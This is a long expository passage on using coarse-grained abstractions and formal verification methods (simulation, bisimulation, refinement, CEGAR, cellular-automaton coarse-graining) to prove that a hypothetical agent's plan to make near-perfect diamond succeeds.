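Suppose the goal is a result between 4 and 5.5. The inner range lies entirely within the goal, but *x* = 2 gives a result of 2, which misses it. The inner range shows only that success is possible. The outer range, [1, 7], does not fit within the goal, so an agent that uses it will correctly reject the plan. It will also reject the plan if the goal is a result of at least 2, even though every *x* achieves that, because [1, 7] includes values below 2. To be safe, the agent must check that an enlarged set of possible outcomes fits inside a shrunken goal.

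### What density shows about bonds

We can now test the coarse predicate "the density is at least 3.50 grams per cubic centimetre". Density here is the solid's mass divided by its own volume, since the same *N* atoms fill about 1.55 cubic centimetres as graphite. *Density, sp3 fraction, and cross-sectional structure of amorphous carbon films* (Ferrari, Libassi and colleagues, 2000) gives the density of diamond as 3.515, and the online handbook KnowledgeDoor lists 2.26 for graphite.

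Suppose that the solid contains only diamond and graphite, each at its ordinary density, and that graphite takes up a fraction *v* of the volume. Then

3.515(1 − *v*) + 2.26*v* ≥ 3.50

*v* ≤ 0.015 / 1.255 ≈ 0.012

So at most 1.2% of the volume is graphite. This looks too much for a 99% threshold, but the goal counts atoms, and graphite has fewer of them per cubic centimetre. The graphite contains at most

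(0.012 × 2.26) / 3.50 ≈ 0.0077

or 0.77% of the atoms. That leaves 0.23% of the atoms, or about 4 × 10²⁰, for everything else that can go wrong, such as diamond atoms at the edge of a grain that lack a neighbour. If the diamond were a heap of separate cubic grains with bare faces, pressed together without gaps, the grains would have to be at least 240 nanometres across. With that further premise about the grains, *Q* implies *P*.

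By the same formula, the graphite alone would use up the whole 1% at a density of about 3.496, so the agent has to measure the density to within about 0.1%. If the instrument reads 0.01 too high, as much as 1.3% of the atoms could be in graphite. The choice of handbook also matters. KnowledgeDoor lists 3.513 for diamond instead of 3.515, which lowers the limit on graphite from 1.2% of the volume to 1.0%.

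*Q* is also incomplete. Diamond with tiny empty pores that make up 0.5% of its volume has a density of 3.497 and fails the test, however good the crystal is. A more interesting case is *amorphous* carbon, in which the atoms do not form a regular crystal. Ferrari and colleagues measured the densities of thin films by reflecting X-rays off them, and used the energy that electrons lost in passing through the films to find what fraction of the atoms had diamond-like bonding, with four neighbours each. For films without hydrogen, they fitted a straight line:

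density = 1.92 + 1.37 × (fraction of atoms with diamond-like bonding)

If every atom had four carbon neighbours, the density would be only about 3.3. Such a material would satisfy *P* perfectly and the agent would still reject it. (It would be an extrapolation, since the densest film had a density of 3.26, with 88% of its atoms bonded like those in diamond.)

A solid with a density of 3.50 could be diamond mixed with nearly 7% amorphous carbon by volume, far above the limit for graphite. Amorphous carbon dense enough to make up that much of the solid has very few atoms with missing neighbours, and amorphous carbon with many such atoms is so light that little of it can be present. If the fitted line holds throughout, at most about 0.6% of all the atoms would be short of a neighbour, so *P* would still hold even though the premise that the solid contained only diamond and graphite was false.

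### Inclusions that are denser than diamond

Metal does much more damage. Suppose that the solid also contains inclusions with a density of 8, roughly that of an iron-nickel alloy, and that they take up a fraction *m* of the volume. The condition on the graphite becomes

*v* ≤ (0.015 + 4.485*m*) / 1.255

and the limit rises quickly with the amount of metal:

| Metal, by volume | Most graphite possible, by volume | Most carbon atoms in graphite |
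|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.2% | 0.77% |
| 1% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| 5% | 19% | 14% |
| 21.6% | 78.4% | 100% |

The last row describes a block of graphite and metal that has a density of 3.50 and contains no diamond. The proof fails with much less metal, since at only 0.1% metal the graphite alone could use up the 1% allowance.

An agent that makes diamond is quite likely to run into this problem. One standard industrial method dissolves graphite in molten nickel, cobalt or iron at high pressure, as *Diamond for High-Power, High-Frequency, and Terahertz Plasma Wave Electronics* explains, and some of the metal can stay in the diamond. *The composition of the fluid phase in inclusions in synthetic HPHT diamonds* reports inclusions of nickel-iron alloy in diamonds grown from such a melt. Manufacturers also leave metal in on purpose. *Microstructural Evolution of Diamond-Based Composites at High Temperature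 and High Pressure* examines materials in which cobalt, or an alloy of cobalt, nickel and iron, fills the spaces between diamond particles and binds them together.

The proof therefore needs the premise that nothing in the solid is denser than diamond, and this premise goes into the trusted model unless the agent can establish it another way. Weighing the solid would help, since the *N* carbon atoms weigh about 3.5 grams and the block without any diamond would weigh about 6.9 grams. But to detect 0.1% of metal, the agent would have to know *N* to within about 0.2%.

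Removing the metal isn't quite enough, because some forms of pure carbon could also be denser than ordinary diamond. *Novel high symmetry super-hard C48 and C32 allotropes* (2025) mentions a predicted crystal, modelled on the structure of quartz, with a density of 3.67. A mixture of this crystal and graphite could be 12% graphite by volume and still pass. The crystal comes from calculations, but a proof that relies on "the solid is pure carbon" would still have to rule it out. A solid made entirely of carbon-13 could also pass with more than a fifth of its volume in graphite, because carbon-13 atoms are about 8% heavier than ordinary carbon atoms and form the same bonds.

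### Adding up small cells

The goal concerns a count, and counts add up. Divide the solid into cells and assign every atom to exactly one of them. If the agent can prove that cell *i* contains at least *L*ᵢ four-bonded atoms in every microstate compatible with that cell's coarse state, then

*n*₄(*x*) ≥ *L*₁ + *L*₂ + *L*₃ + …

and *P* follows if the sum is at least 0.99*N*. Cells with the same coarse state can share one proof, so the agent needs one argument for each kind of cell and a count of how many there are.

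With cells 0.1 millimetres across, a cubic centimetre contains a million of them, each with about 1.76 × 10¹⁷ atoms. Suppose that 995,000 cells pass a test which guarantees that at least 99.5% of their atoms are four-bonded, and that the agent knows nothing about the other 5,000. If every cell contains the same number of atoms, the guaranteed fraction is

0.995 × 0.995 = 0.990025

which is just enough. Atoms at the edge of a cell may have neighbours in the next cell, but the agent can count all of them as failures. At this size they are only about five atoms in a million, and the argument for each cell then doesn't depend on what surrounds it.

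Checking the density of each cell also makes metal easier to detect. The agent can require every cell's density to be at least 3.50 and no more than 3.515. The block of graphite and metal has the right average density, but if the pieces of metal are much larger than the cells, nearly every cell will be far too heavy or far too light. If the metal is spread more finely than the cells, each cell can still have the right density. To detect the metal in the composites with a metal binder, for instance, the cells would have to be smaller than the diamond particles.

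Adding the worst cases is always sound, but it can be too cautious because they may not be able to happen together. Ascari and colleagues give an example in which *x* lies in [0, 3] and *y* is 5 − *x*. Interval analysis gives a range of [2, 5] for *y* and [2, 8] for *x* + *y*, although *x* + *y* is always 5. The same would happen if atoms could move between two cells, since the analysis might count a missing atom as lost from both. Goubault and Putot avoid this by recording which uncertainties quantities share, and in their method addition introduces no further error.

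This approach depends on the goal being a sum. If the goal were a single unbroken crystal, proving that each cell is perfect would establish very little, because the crystal in one cell might be tilted relative to the crystal in the next.

### Why temperature and pressure are not enough

An engineer can control temperature and pressure more directly than other quantities, but as a coarse state they are nearly useless for this goal. A diamond ring and a pencil can lie on the same desk at the same temperature and pressure, so the block for those values contains microstates that satisfy *P* and others that don't.

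Other temperatures and pressures have the same problem. In classical physics, the temperature of a solid depends on how fast its atoms are moving, not on where they are. So if we start from any microstate of diamond, keep all the momenta, and rearrange the atoms into a disordered jumble with whatever spacing gives the original pressure, the jumble has the same coarse state as the diamond but fails *P*. We can do this for every block, so the inner approximation is empty, and no proof that starts from temperature and pressure alone can establish the goal.

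A phase diagram of carbon, which shows the most stable form at each temperature and pressure, doesn't solve this problem, because the carbon in the box may not be in its most stable form. Manufacturers also grow diamond from a gas, by *chemical vapour deposition*, and *Diamond for High-Power, High-Frequency, and Terahertz Plasma Wave Electronics* notes that this process works in the region of the diagram where graphite is the stable form.

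Ascari and colleagues found a related difficulty in program analysis. Suppose an analysis can store only sets of the form "all whole numbers outside a certain interval". Every such set is either infinite or empty, so only the empty set fits inside {0}, and the analysis loses all its information when the program sets a variable to 0. We could add {0} to the list of sets, but if the program then adds 1 to the variable, we need {1} as well. A list of inner approximations must also include the union of any two sets on it, so a list with many single numbers becomes enormous. Ascari and colleagues proved that if the sets on a list can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and at least one of them is a single number, then some addition in the program will make the analysis return the empty set when a better answer was on the list. Their theorem concerns values that change as a program runs, whereas the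 blocks of carbon are fixed. But in both cases the inner approximation is empty because every available nonempty set is too large to fit inside the target.

Strictly speaking, density has the same defect as temperature and pressure. Nothing in the definition of a microstate prevents someone from squeezing a jumble of carbon atoms until its density is 3.50. The earlier calculation worked because it assumed that every part of the solid was either diamond or graphite at its ordinary density, and this excluded the jumbles before the proof began. If *M*(*x*) stands for that premise, together with the one about the size of the grains, the agent has really proved that

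if *Q*(*f*(*x*)) and *M*(*x*), then *P*(*x*).

Like *P*, *M* is a statement about atoms that the agent can't check atom by atom. The agent can assume *M* as part of the trusted model, based on experience with real carbon. Or it can accept that the block contains the jumbles and try to prove that they are extraordinarily improbable, which would give it a proof about almost every microstate instead of every one.

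## When the implication survives actions and time: simulation, refinement and bisimulation

A sound coarse predicate describes a single moment, but the agent has to predict what will be true after it acts. With the gas that attacked the four atoms, two microstates with a total of 15 ended up with different totals, so the present total doesn't determine the next one. In the approach used by engineers who verify hardware, the coarse description lists every total that might come next, and the proof has to work for all of them.

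### A coarse system that includes every real step

A *transition system* consists of a set of states, some of which are possible starting states, and a set of permitted steps between states. We write *x* → *x*′ when the system can step from *x* to *x*′. A *run* is an endless sequence of such steps from a starting state. (If nothing more happens, the last state repeats forever.)

Clarke, Grumberg and Long (1994), in *Model Checking and Abstraction*, use an abstraction map to turn such a system into a coarse one:

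- A coarse state is a possible starting state if its block contains one.
- *y* → *y*′ if at least one microstate in the block of *y* steps to a microstate in the block of *y*′.

With the gas, a total of 16 stays at 16. A total of 15 can stay at 15 or fall to 11, because the gas damages (3, 4, 4, 4) but not the other three microstates in the block.

One system *simulates* another if it can match every step the other takes. Here that means:

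if *x* → *x*′, then *f*(*x*) → *f*(*x*′).

This is true by construction. If *x* → *x*′, then *x* is in the block of *f*(*x*) and steps to *x*′, which is in the block of *f*(*x*′), so the coarse system has the step *f*(*x*) → *f*(*x*′) by definition. Applying this to each step of a run *x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂, … shows that *f*(*x*₀), *f*(*x*₁), *f*(*x*₂), … is a run of the coarse system.

Suppose the agent proves, without referring to individual atoms, that a sound predicate *Q* holds at the tenth step of every coarse run. The image of any run of the atoms is a coarse run, so *Q*(*f*(*x*₁₀)) is true. Because *Q* is sound, *P*(*x*₁₀) is also true.

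Clarke and colleagues proved this in general. Their preservation theorem covers any claim about *all* runs that combines basic conditions on the state with "and", "or", "at the next step", "always", "eventually" and "until". If such a claim is true of the coarse system, it is also true of the original. A claim that is false of the coarse system may still be true of the original, so the agent can reject good plans but won't accept bad ones.

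The theorem still holds if the coarse system has extra steps. Clarke and colleagues rely on this because working out exactly which coarse steps are possible often takes too much computation, so they calculate a list from the program's text that may include a few extra steps. The trusted model for carbon can also include extra steps, which makes the agent somewhat more cautious, but it must not omit a step that can happen. If its rule for "heat the box" ignores the possibility that air leaks in, no coarse step leads from diamond to carbon dioxide, and the agent can give a valid proof that the diamond survives even though it could burn.

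Clarke and colleagues used this method to verify an arithmetic circuit with 64 registers of 64 bits each and more than 10¹³⁰⁰ reachable states. To check addition, they tracked only three registers, the two that supply the numbers and the one that receives the sum. They recorded only whether each held the first number, the second number, their sum or something else. They kept the numbers symbolic, so a single check covered every possible pair. It took about six and a half hours of computer time.

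Even 10¹³⁰⁰ is tiny compared with the box of carbon, where the number of ways to place the nitrogen atoms alone had about 6 × 10²⁰ digits. The circuit was manageable because its registers all work alike and its designers had written down its complete rules in a form that a computer can apply to a whole block at once. The laws that govern atoms are short too, but nobody knows how to apply them to a whole block of carbon, which is a bigger obstacle than the number of states.

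### Claims that need guaranteed steps

A coarse run may not correspond to any real run. The step from *y* to *y*′ may be possible from one microstate and the step from *y*′ to *y*″ from another, with no microstate from which both can happen in turn. So a coarse proof that *some* run turns the graphite into diamond does not show that any real run does.

A coarse system can also keep moving when the original is stuck, because a block can take a step if any one of its microstates can. Clarke and colleagues note that ruling this out requires proving the stronger claim that the system makes progress. One of them adds in a footnote that people really want this stronger claim anyway, because they prefer systems that will do something useful to systems that might.

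To prove that a run exists, the agent needs to know which steps are guaranteed. De Alfaro, Godefroid and Jagadeesan, in *Three-Valued Abstractions of Games*, describe two types of transition:

- A *may transition* leads from *y* to *y*′ if some microstate in the block of *y* can step into the block of *y*′.
- A *must transition* leads from *y* to *y*′ if every microstate in the block of *y* can step into the block of *y*′.

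The coarse steps defined earlier are all may transitions. In the gas example, no must transition leads from 15 to 15, because (3, 4, 4, 4) doesn't go there, and none leads from 15 to 11. But every microstate with a total of 15 goes to one or the other. De Alfaro and colleagues therefore let a must transition lead to a set of coarse states, here {15, 11}. An agent can rely on such a transition only if every state in the set is acceptable.

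If every may transition is also a must transition to the same single coarse state, the abstraction map is a *bisimulation*. Each system can then match the steps of the other, and claims about some run pass between the two levels as well as claims about all runs. When each microstate has only one possible next state, bisimulation means that all the members of a block move together into the same next block. This is closed dynamics in its simplest form. (Lumpability is the corresponding condition for probabilities, and approximate bisimulation allows a limited mismatch.)

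In arithmetic, for example, the remainder of a sum or product depends only on the remainders of the numbers being added or multiplied, so it can be calculated without knowing the full numbers. Clarke and colleagues used this to check a 16-bit multiplier. They verified the remainder of its answer on division by several numbers with no common factors, and together these remainders determine the whole answer.

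They found that exact abstractions generally simplify very little, but their condition was stricter than bisimulation. It requires every microstate in one block to be able to step to *every* microstate in the next, whereas bisimulation requires only that each can step to at least one. Bisimulation is still hard for a physical system to satisfy, because a single microstate that behaves differently from the rest of its block breaks it, as (3, 4, 4, 4) does.

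### A crystal that never finishes growing

The preservation theorem allows claims that every run *eventually* reaches a goal, but these are easy to lose when the description gets coarser. Consider a model of a growing crystal with four states:

empty → seeded → growing → finished → finished → …

Every run is finished after three steps. Now merge "seeded" and "growing" into one coarse state, "under way". The coarse system has these steps:

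- empty → under way, because empty → seeded
- under way → under way, because seeded → growing
- under way → finished, because growing → finished
- finished → finished

It therefore allows the run "empty, under way, under way, under way, …", which never finishes. No real crystal in the model behaves like this, but the agent can no longer prove that the crystal will ever be finished, so it takes its default action. The merger can't hide a real failure, though, because any real run that never finished would still have an image among the coarse runs.

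Undoing the merger solves the problem here, but if growth took a thousand layers, giving the agent a separate coarse state for each would be tedious. A shorter proof uses a quantity that can't decrease forever, such as the number of layers still to grow. If every step reduces that number by at least one, the crystal is finished after at most a thousand steps. The reduction must have a fixed minimum size, because if each hour added half as much diamond as the hour before, the crystal would grow forever without reaching twice the first hour's growth.

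A claim about all the next states is automatically true if there are no next states, as Dams, Gerth and Grumberg point out in *Abstract Interpretation of Reactive Systems*. Suppose the trusted model has no rule for what happens above 4000 K. The agent could then prove that every outcome of heating the box to 5000 K is diamond, because the model gives no outcomes. To prove that every run eventually reaches a goal, one must therefore also prove that every state reached before the goal has a next state. De Alfaro and colleagues' definition similarly requires every state to have at least one may transition.

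### When the agent chooses and nature responds

A crystal growing by itself involves no decisions, but an agent chooses an action that can have several possible outcomes. The agent needs an action that succeeds whichever outcome occurs. Requiring a proof that every run succeeds would be too strict, because it would include bad actions the agent has no intention of taking. A proof that some run succeeds would be far too lenient, because it would let the agent choose the outcome as well as the action.

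*Alternating simulation*, which *Alternating refinement relations* (1998) introduced, is the version of simulation for this situation. Each coarse action comes with a list of permitted coarse outcomes. The condition is:

for every microstate *x* in the block of *y* and every coarse action *b* available at *y*, there is a concrete action *a* such that every outcome of *a* from *x* lies in a block that *b* permits.

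Suppose the agent has a coarse plan that succeeds against every permitted outcome. It takes a concrete action that matches the plan's first coarse action. Whichever permitted outcome occurs, the new microstate lies in a block for which the plan has a next action, and the agent repeats this until it reaches the goal. As *Characterizing simulation relations through control architectures in abstraction-based control* (2024) explains, alternating simulation guarantees that any controller for the coarse system can be turned into one for the concrete system.

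If the coarse description yields no such plan, one may still exist that the description is too vague to reveal. De Alfaro and colleagues therefore allow three verdicts on a game: one player can certainly achieve its goal, the other can certainly prevent it, or the description doesn't determine which.

The guarantee may not help an agent that doesn't know the microstate. In the four-atom example, suppose the agent has a tool that it can aim at any one atom. The tool adds a bond if the atom has fewer than four neighbours and breaks one if it already has four. Let the coarse action "repair" lead from a total of 15 to a total of 16. Every microstate with a total of 15 has an atom the agent could aim at to reach 16, so alternating simulation holds and the agent can prove that "repair" works. But the agent knows only the total. If the microstate is (4, 4, 4, 3) and it aims at the first atom, it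 gets (3, 4, 4, 3), where only two atoms have four neighbours, so *P* goes from true to false.

*Feedback Refinement Relations for the Synthesis of Symbolic Controllers* (2015) gives an example of the same problem in control engineering, and argues that it is intrinsic to alternating simulation rather than a flaw in some particular method. Its remedy, *feedback refinement*, lets the controller use only the coarse state. For the diamond agent, this amounts to reversing the order of two phrases in the condition:

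for every coarse action *b* available at *y*, there is a concrete action *a* such that, for every microstate *x* in the block of *y*, every outcome of *a* from *x* lies in a block that *b* permits.

No single aim works for all four microstates, so "repair" fails this test and the agent can't use it. Heating or squeezing the whole box has a better chance, because the agent doesn't have to find the faulty atoms first.

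Another drawback of alternating simulation is that the controller may have to run a copy of the coarse system alongside the real one to keep track of its plan. The diamond agent doesn't have this problem, because *f* gives each concrete state only one coarse state. *Memoryless concretization relation* (2024) shows that the current concrete state is enough in that case. But the paper also points out that feedback refinement restricts the controller to one fixed response per block. A controller that can measure more than the coarse state might do better.

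### Refinement, from the specification down

Software engineers usually approach the same relation from the other end. They begin with a coarse description, the *specification*, and then build something more detailed that is supposed to obey it. Abadi and Lamport, in *The Existence of Refinement Mappings*, say that a lower-level system *implements* a higher-level one if the higher level allows every externally visible behaviour that the lower level allows. To prove this, one looks for a *refinement mapping*, a function from lower-level states to higher-level states that

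1. leaves the visible part of the state unchanged,
2. takes starting states to starting states,
3. takes each lower-level step either to a higher-level step or to no change at all, and
4. respects any requirement that something must eventually happen.

The map *f* from microstates to coarse states plays the same role. The third condition is convenient for matter because atoms jiggle constantly while the density stays the same, and a coarse description shouldn't need a step for every jiggle.

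*Prophecy Made Simple* (Lamport and Merz, 2020) illustrates the idea with a program that receives whole numbers and outputs their average so far. One version stores only the count and sum of the numbers received, while another stores the entire list. The refinement mapping computes the count and sum from the list, leaving out the newest number until the program has output the new average. One can then check step by step that both versions give the same averages.

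The check fails for some states, such as a list that contains a word instead of numbers, and the same problem arises for carbon. Such a list can never occur, but the proof has to establish this separately, by showing that the list contains only numbers at the start and that no step changes that. A condition like this is called an *invariant*.

For the diamond agent, the premise *M*, which linked density to bonds by limiting what the solid can contain, has to be an invariant. The agent's own action might make *M* false, for example by leaving molten nickel in the diamond. So the agent must prove that *M* is true now and that

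if *M*(*x*) and *x* → *x*′, then *M*(*x*′)

for every step that its plan allows. If *M* can be false for a while in the middle of the plan, the agent needs some other proof that it is true again at the end.

Sometimes no refinement mapping exists even though the lower level does implement the higher one. The specification may track something about the past, such as the highest temperature the carbon has ever reached, which can differ between two samples with identical microstates. Abadi and Lamport solve this by adding a *history variable* to the lower level, which records the past without affecting anything else. When the specification makes a choice earlier than the implementation does, they add a *prophecy variable*, which predicts the choice. They proved that, under three technical assumptions, adding these variables always makes a refinement mapping possible. However, Lamport and Merz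 report that they never managed to define the original prophecy variables for a realistic example, and they offer a simpler kind.

Refinement removes possible runs, which is harmless if the requirement applies to each run separately, such as "every run ends with *P* true". But it can break requirements that compare runs with one another. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, give the example of a system that may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. This system meets the requirement that its set of possible outputs doesn't depend on the secret, because both 0 and 1 are always possible. A system that always outputs the secret bit is a refinement of it, since the original allowed that behaviour, but it reveals the secret. Mantel (2001) proposed refinement operations that preserve this type of security.

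Clarkson and Schneider call requirements on whole sets of runs *hyperproperties*, and they show that refinement preserves the ones that remain true whenever runs are removed. A requirement on an average over all runs, such as mean response time (their example) or the average yield of diamond, can fail when runs are removed. A coarse system that includes both good and bad runs may have an acceptable average yield even if only the bad runs can really happen. An agent that compares expected utilities therefore needs a coarse system with justified probabilities as well as a list of possible steps.

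### Splitting blocks when a proof fails

When a coarse proof fails, the plan may be bad or the blocks may be too big. *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement*, by Clarke, Grumberg and three colleagues, describes an automatic way to find out which. Their method starts with large blocks and splits them only when a failed proof gives a reason to. The growing crystal can serve as an example. It is modelled on their traffic light, which appears to stay on "go" forever once green and yellow are merged.

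1. **Check the coarse system.** The claim is that every run eventually reaches "finished". It fails.
2. **Find a coarse counterexample.** The checking program returns "empty, under way, under way, under way, …".
3. **Test it concretely.** Begin with all the real starting states in the first block. Follow every possible step from them, and keep only the states that land in the next block of the counterexample. This gives {empty}, then {seeded}, then {growing}. The next set is empty, because "growing" leads only to "finished". No real run follows the counterexample, so it is *spurious*. If real states had kept pace with the whole counterexample, the procedure would have stopped and reported a genuine failure.
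4. **Split the block responsible.** The real run had reached "growing" when it left the counterexample. The misleading step from "under way" to itself came from "seeded". Put "growing" and "seeded" in separate blocks.
5. **Repeat.** The claim is now true of the coarse system, and by the preservation theorem it is true of the original.

Clarke and colleagues proved that the procedure always reaches an answer for finite systems if the claim's counterexamples are simple paths or loops. In the worst case, it keeps splitting blocks until each holds a single state. They also proved that finding the split that adds the fewest blocks is NP-hard, so a method that is fast in every case is very unlikely to exist. Their program uses a quick method that may split more than it needs to.

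They tried it on a design for a multimedia processor from Fujitsu with about 500 latches, each of which stores one bit. Two other verification programs had failed on this design. Theirs simplified 144 of the variables, needed only three rounds of splitting, and found a bug that nobody had noticed. But Fujitsu's engineers had already simplified the description of the processor by hand, cutting it from about 61,500 lines to 10,600.

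### Testing a counterexample on matter

The third step is the difficult one for carbon. For a circuit, a computer can represent an enormous set of states with a compact formula and calculate where they all go. There is no comparable way to follow every microstate of the box of carbon that has a given density. Loops are harder still, because the test may have to go around a loop about as many times as there are states in the loop's smallest block.

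Suppose the agent plans to heat a diamond, and the coarse system allows a run in which part of it turns into graphite. The agent could simulate some of the microstates or heat a few real samples. If graphite appears in a properly controlled experiment, the counterexample is real. If it doesn't appear, the agent has learned much less, because the microstates it didn't try might behave differently. A simulation is also less reliable because its approximations might have produced or prevented the graphite.

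To show that the counterexample is spurious, the agent needs an argument that covers the whole block. Conservation laws can provide one. If the coarse system allows a run in which the amount of metal in a sealed box rises, the agent can reject that run without simulating anything, as long as in the trusted model no metal can enter the box and the process doesn't turn other elements into metal. Most counterexamples are harder to dismiss. An agent could also delete a coarse step because nobody has observed it. This may be reasonable, but the agent is then assuming, as part of the trusted model, that the step can't happen, and hasn't proved it.

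Splitting a block helps an agent only if the agent can tell which part it is in. In the gas example, the coarse counterexample from a total of 15 to a total of 11 is real, because the microstate (3, 4, 4, 4) makes that transition. Dividing the block according to whether the first atom is short of a neighbour would separate this microstate from the three safe ones. If the agent can inspect the first atom, it can let the gas in when that atom has four neighbours and keep it out otherwise. Without that measurement, the agent can't use the finer description to decide whether to let the gas in.

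For the real crystal, a kitchen scale is enough to usefully split the block of density 3.50, because the graphite and metal together weigh about twice as much as the diamond. The arrangement of a few defects might matter just as much to what happens next, but the agent may have no instrument that can detect a difference in it.

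## When coarse quantities obey laws of their own

The coarse systems in the last section listed every step that might come next, and a plan had to succeed whichever one occurred. Planning is much easier when the present coarse state determines the next one. Engineers rely on something like this when they use a steel bar's temperature to calculate how it will cool, without knowing where any of its atoms are.

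### The commuting condition

Suppose that the system is deterministic, and write *F*(*x*) for the microstate that follows *x*. The coarse quantities have a law of their own if there is a function *G* on coarse states such that

*f*(*F*(*x*)) = *G*(*f*(*x*)) for every microstate *x*.

On the left-hand side, the atoms move first and we describe the result coarsely. On the right-hand side, we describe the starting point coarsely and then apply the coarse law. Both routes must give the same answer, which mathematicians express by saying that the two operations commute. For a deterministic system, this is the same as bisimulation. It also covers later times, because

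*f*(*F*(*F*(*x*))) = *G*(*f*(*F*(*x*))) = *G*(*G*(*f*(*x*)))

and so on for any number of steps, with no error building up. An agent with several possible actions needs a *G* for each.

The commuting condition does not involve the goal. If the coarse state of the four atoms exposed to the gas is *n*₄, the number of four-bonded atoms, it determines exactly whether *P* holds. But *n*₄ has no law of its own, because the microstates (4, 4, 4, 3) and (3, 4, 4, 4) both have *n*₄ = 3, and after the gas comes in, one still has 3 and the other has 2. The number of carbon atoms in a sealed box has the opposite problem. It obeys a simple law, since it stays constant, but it does not determine how the atoms are bonded. A proof needs both coarse quantities that obey their own law and a sound predicate *Q* defined on those quantities.

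### Searching for coarse laws

Cellular automata are simple enough to test the condition exhaustively. In an *elementary* cellular automaton, each cell in a row is either 0 or 1, and all cells change at once. A cell's new value depends only on its current value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible combinations of values, and a rule assigns a new value of 0 or 1 to each combination, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules.

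Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, looked for coarse laws by grouping the cells into blocks of *N*:

1. Run the rule for *N* steps on every possible row of three blocks, and record what the middle block becomes. Cells further away can't affect it in that time.
2. Choose a *projection*, which gives each possible block a coarse value.
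3. Check that whenever two rows have the same three coarse values, their middle blocks also end up with the same coarse value.
4. If this holds, the coarse values follow a rule of their own. If it fails, try another projection or another *N*.

Even with two coarse values, there are 2^(2^*N*) − 2 projections to try, excluding the two that give every block the same value. That is 65,534 for blocks of four and about 3.4 × 10³⁸ for blocks of seven. Israeli and Goldenfeld therefore also used a second method, which merges two blocks and then makes any further mergers the condition forces, until the condition holds or all the blocks have merged into one.

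Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarse versions of 240 of the 256 rules. The other 16 were rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their equivalents under swapping left and right, 0 and 1, or both. They suspected that they had failed on these only for lack of computing power. Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, wrote a program that assigns coarse values to one block at a time and drops a partial projection as soon as it breaks the condition. Running on a laptop, the program covered every two-valued projection onto another elementary rule for blocks of up to seven cells. It found no coarse version of the same 16 rules, leaving open whether they have one at some larger block size.

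### Rule 146 in blocks of three

Rule 146 produces patterns that look random. Its name comes from its table of new values, which gives 146 when read as a binary number:

| Left, centre, right | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New centre | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped the cells of the cellular automaton rule 146 in threes and gave each block the value 1 if it was 111 and 0 otherwise. These coarse values follow rule 128, a much simpler rule under which a cell becomes 1 only if it and both its neighbours are 1. One step of rule 128 corresponds to three steps of rule 146.

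For example, start with the blocks 111, 111, 110, whose coarse values are 1, 1, 0. Rule 128 gives the middle block a new value of 0. Rule 146 gives

111111110 → 1111110 → 11110 → 110

where each row is two cells shorter because the new values of the end cells depend on cells outside the row. The middle block has become 110, so its coarse value is 0, as predicted.

A short argument covers all the other cases. For a step of rule 146 to produce 111, the five cells above must form three overlapping triples, each of which is 111, 100 or 001. None of these starts with 01. If the leftmost triple is 100, the next must be 001, and the third would start with 01. If the leftmost is 001, the second would start with 01. The leftmost must therefore be 111, which forces the other two to be 111 as well, so all five cells are 1. By the same reasoning, five ones can come only from seven ones, and seven only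 from nine. The middle block is therefore 111 after three steps if and only if all three blocks were 111 at the start.

The coarse law preserves any goal that depends only on which blocks are all ones, but it doesn't preserve the number of ones. Suppose 3,000 cells form a ring, every cell outside a single damaged block is 1, and the goal is for at least 99% of the cells to be 1. Under rule 128, the damage spreads by one block in each direction at every coarse step, so nine blocks are damaged after four coarse steps. Even if every cell in those blocks were 0, 99.1% of the cells would still be 1, so an agent that knows only the coarse values can prove that the goal is met.

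After five coarse steps (15 fine steps), eleven blocks are damaged and the proof fails. The coarse values no longer determine whether the goal holds. If the damaged block was originally 101, the ring now contains 31 zeros, which is one too many. If it was 010, the ring contains 19 and the goal still holds. The coarse law is exact in both cases, but it gives the same coarse values for both.

Other blocks can follow a law under which damage heals. In *Renormalization for Robust Memory without Synchronization* (2026), a block counts as defective if it contains any defect, and the coarse rule makes every finite patch of defective blocks disappear after finitely many steps. The fine dynamics are noisy, so they follow the coarse rule only with high probability.

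Some coarse laws do preserve a count. Rule 184 is a simple model of traffic in which each 1 is a car that moves right whenever the next cell is empty. Israeli and Goldenfeld found that the number of cars in each pair of cells follows a law of its own. But with blocks of four, the number of cars in each block doesn't determine the later numbers. If the block to the right is empty, both cars in 0011 move into it within four steps, while only one car in 1100 does. Local density can therefore have an exact law at one block size but not at another.

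### A valid law that is useless

Rule 110 can carry out any computation that a computer can, so no algorithm can answer every question about its long-run behaviour. But it has a coarse version that follows rule 0, under which every cell becomes 0 after one step and stays there.

Rule 110 reduces to rule 0 because it never produces the sequence 01010, which can appear only in the starting row. Israeli and Goldenfeld gave that block the coarse value 1 and every other five-cell block the value 0, so all the values are 0 from the first coarse step onwards. The coarse law is correct, but it predicts only the absence of a sequence that rule 110 can't produce. Song and Grochow explain that every reduction to rule 0 works this way, so the figure of 240 rules includes some uninformative coarse laws.

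### Which details a coarse law drops

Israeli and Goldenfeld call a detail *irrelevant* if changing it makes no lasting difference to the fine system itself. For the cellular automaton rule 146, they grouped cells into blocks of six and found two pairs of blocks that the rule soon makes indistinguishable, so 62 coarse values can represent the 64 possible blocks. Dropping only irrelevant details keeps all the long-run behaviour of the original system, and therefore all its complexity.

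A detail is *relevant* if changing it alters the fine system's future, perhaps forever. A coarse law can still drop a relevant detail if the change never affects the coarse values. Under rule 146, a row of all 0s never changes, but a row with a single 1 has two 1s after the first step, two after the second and four after the third, and the pattern keeps spreading. In the reduction to rule 128, the coarse values of both rows stay 0 forever.

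The chaotic vibrations of a cold diamond are relevant in this sense, even though they leave every atom's neighbours unchanged. A coarse law for the crystal would have to drop relevant details like these, because a law that dropped only irrelevant ones would still be chaotic.

### Computational irreducibility

Stephen Wolfram proposed that many complicated automata are computationally irreducible, meaning that predicting them takes as much work as running them. He also suggested that such systems are common in nature and that this is why physicists find complex systems so hard to predict. Israeli and Goldenfeld reply that his argument assumes people want to predict every detail.

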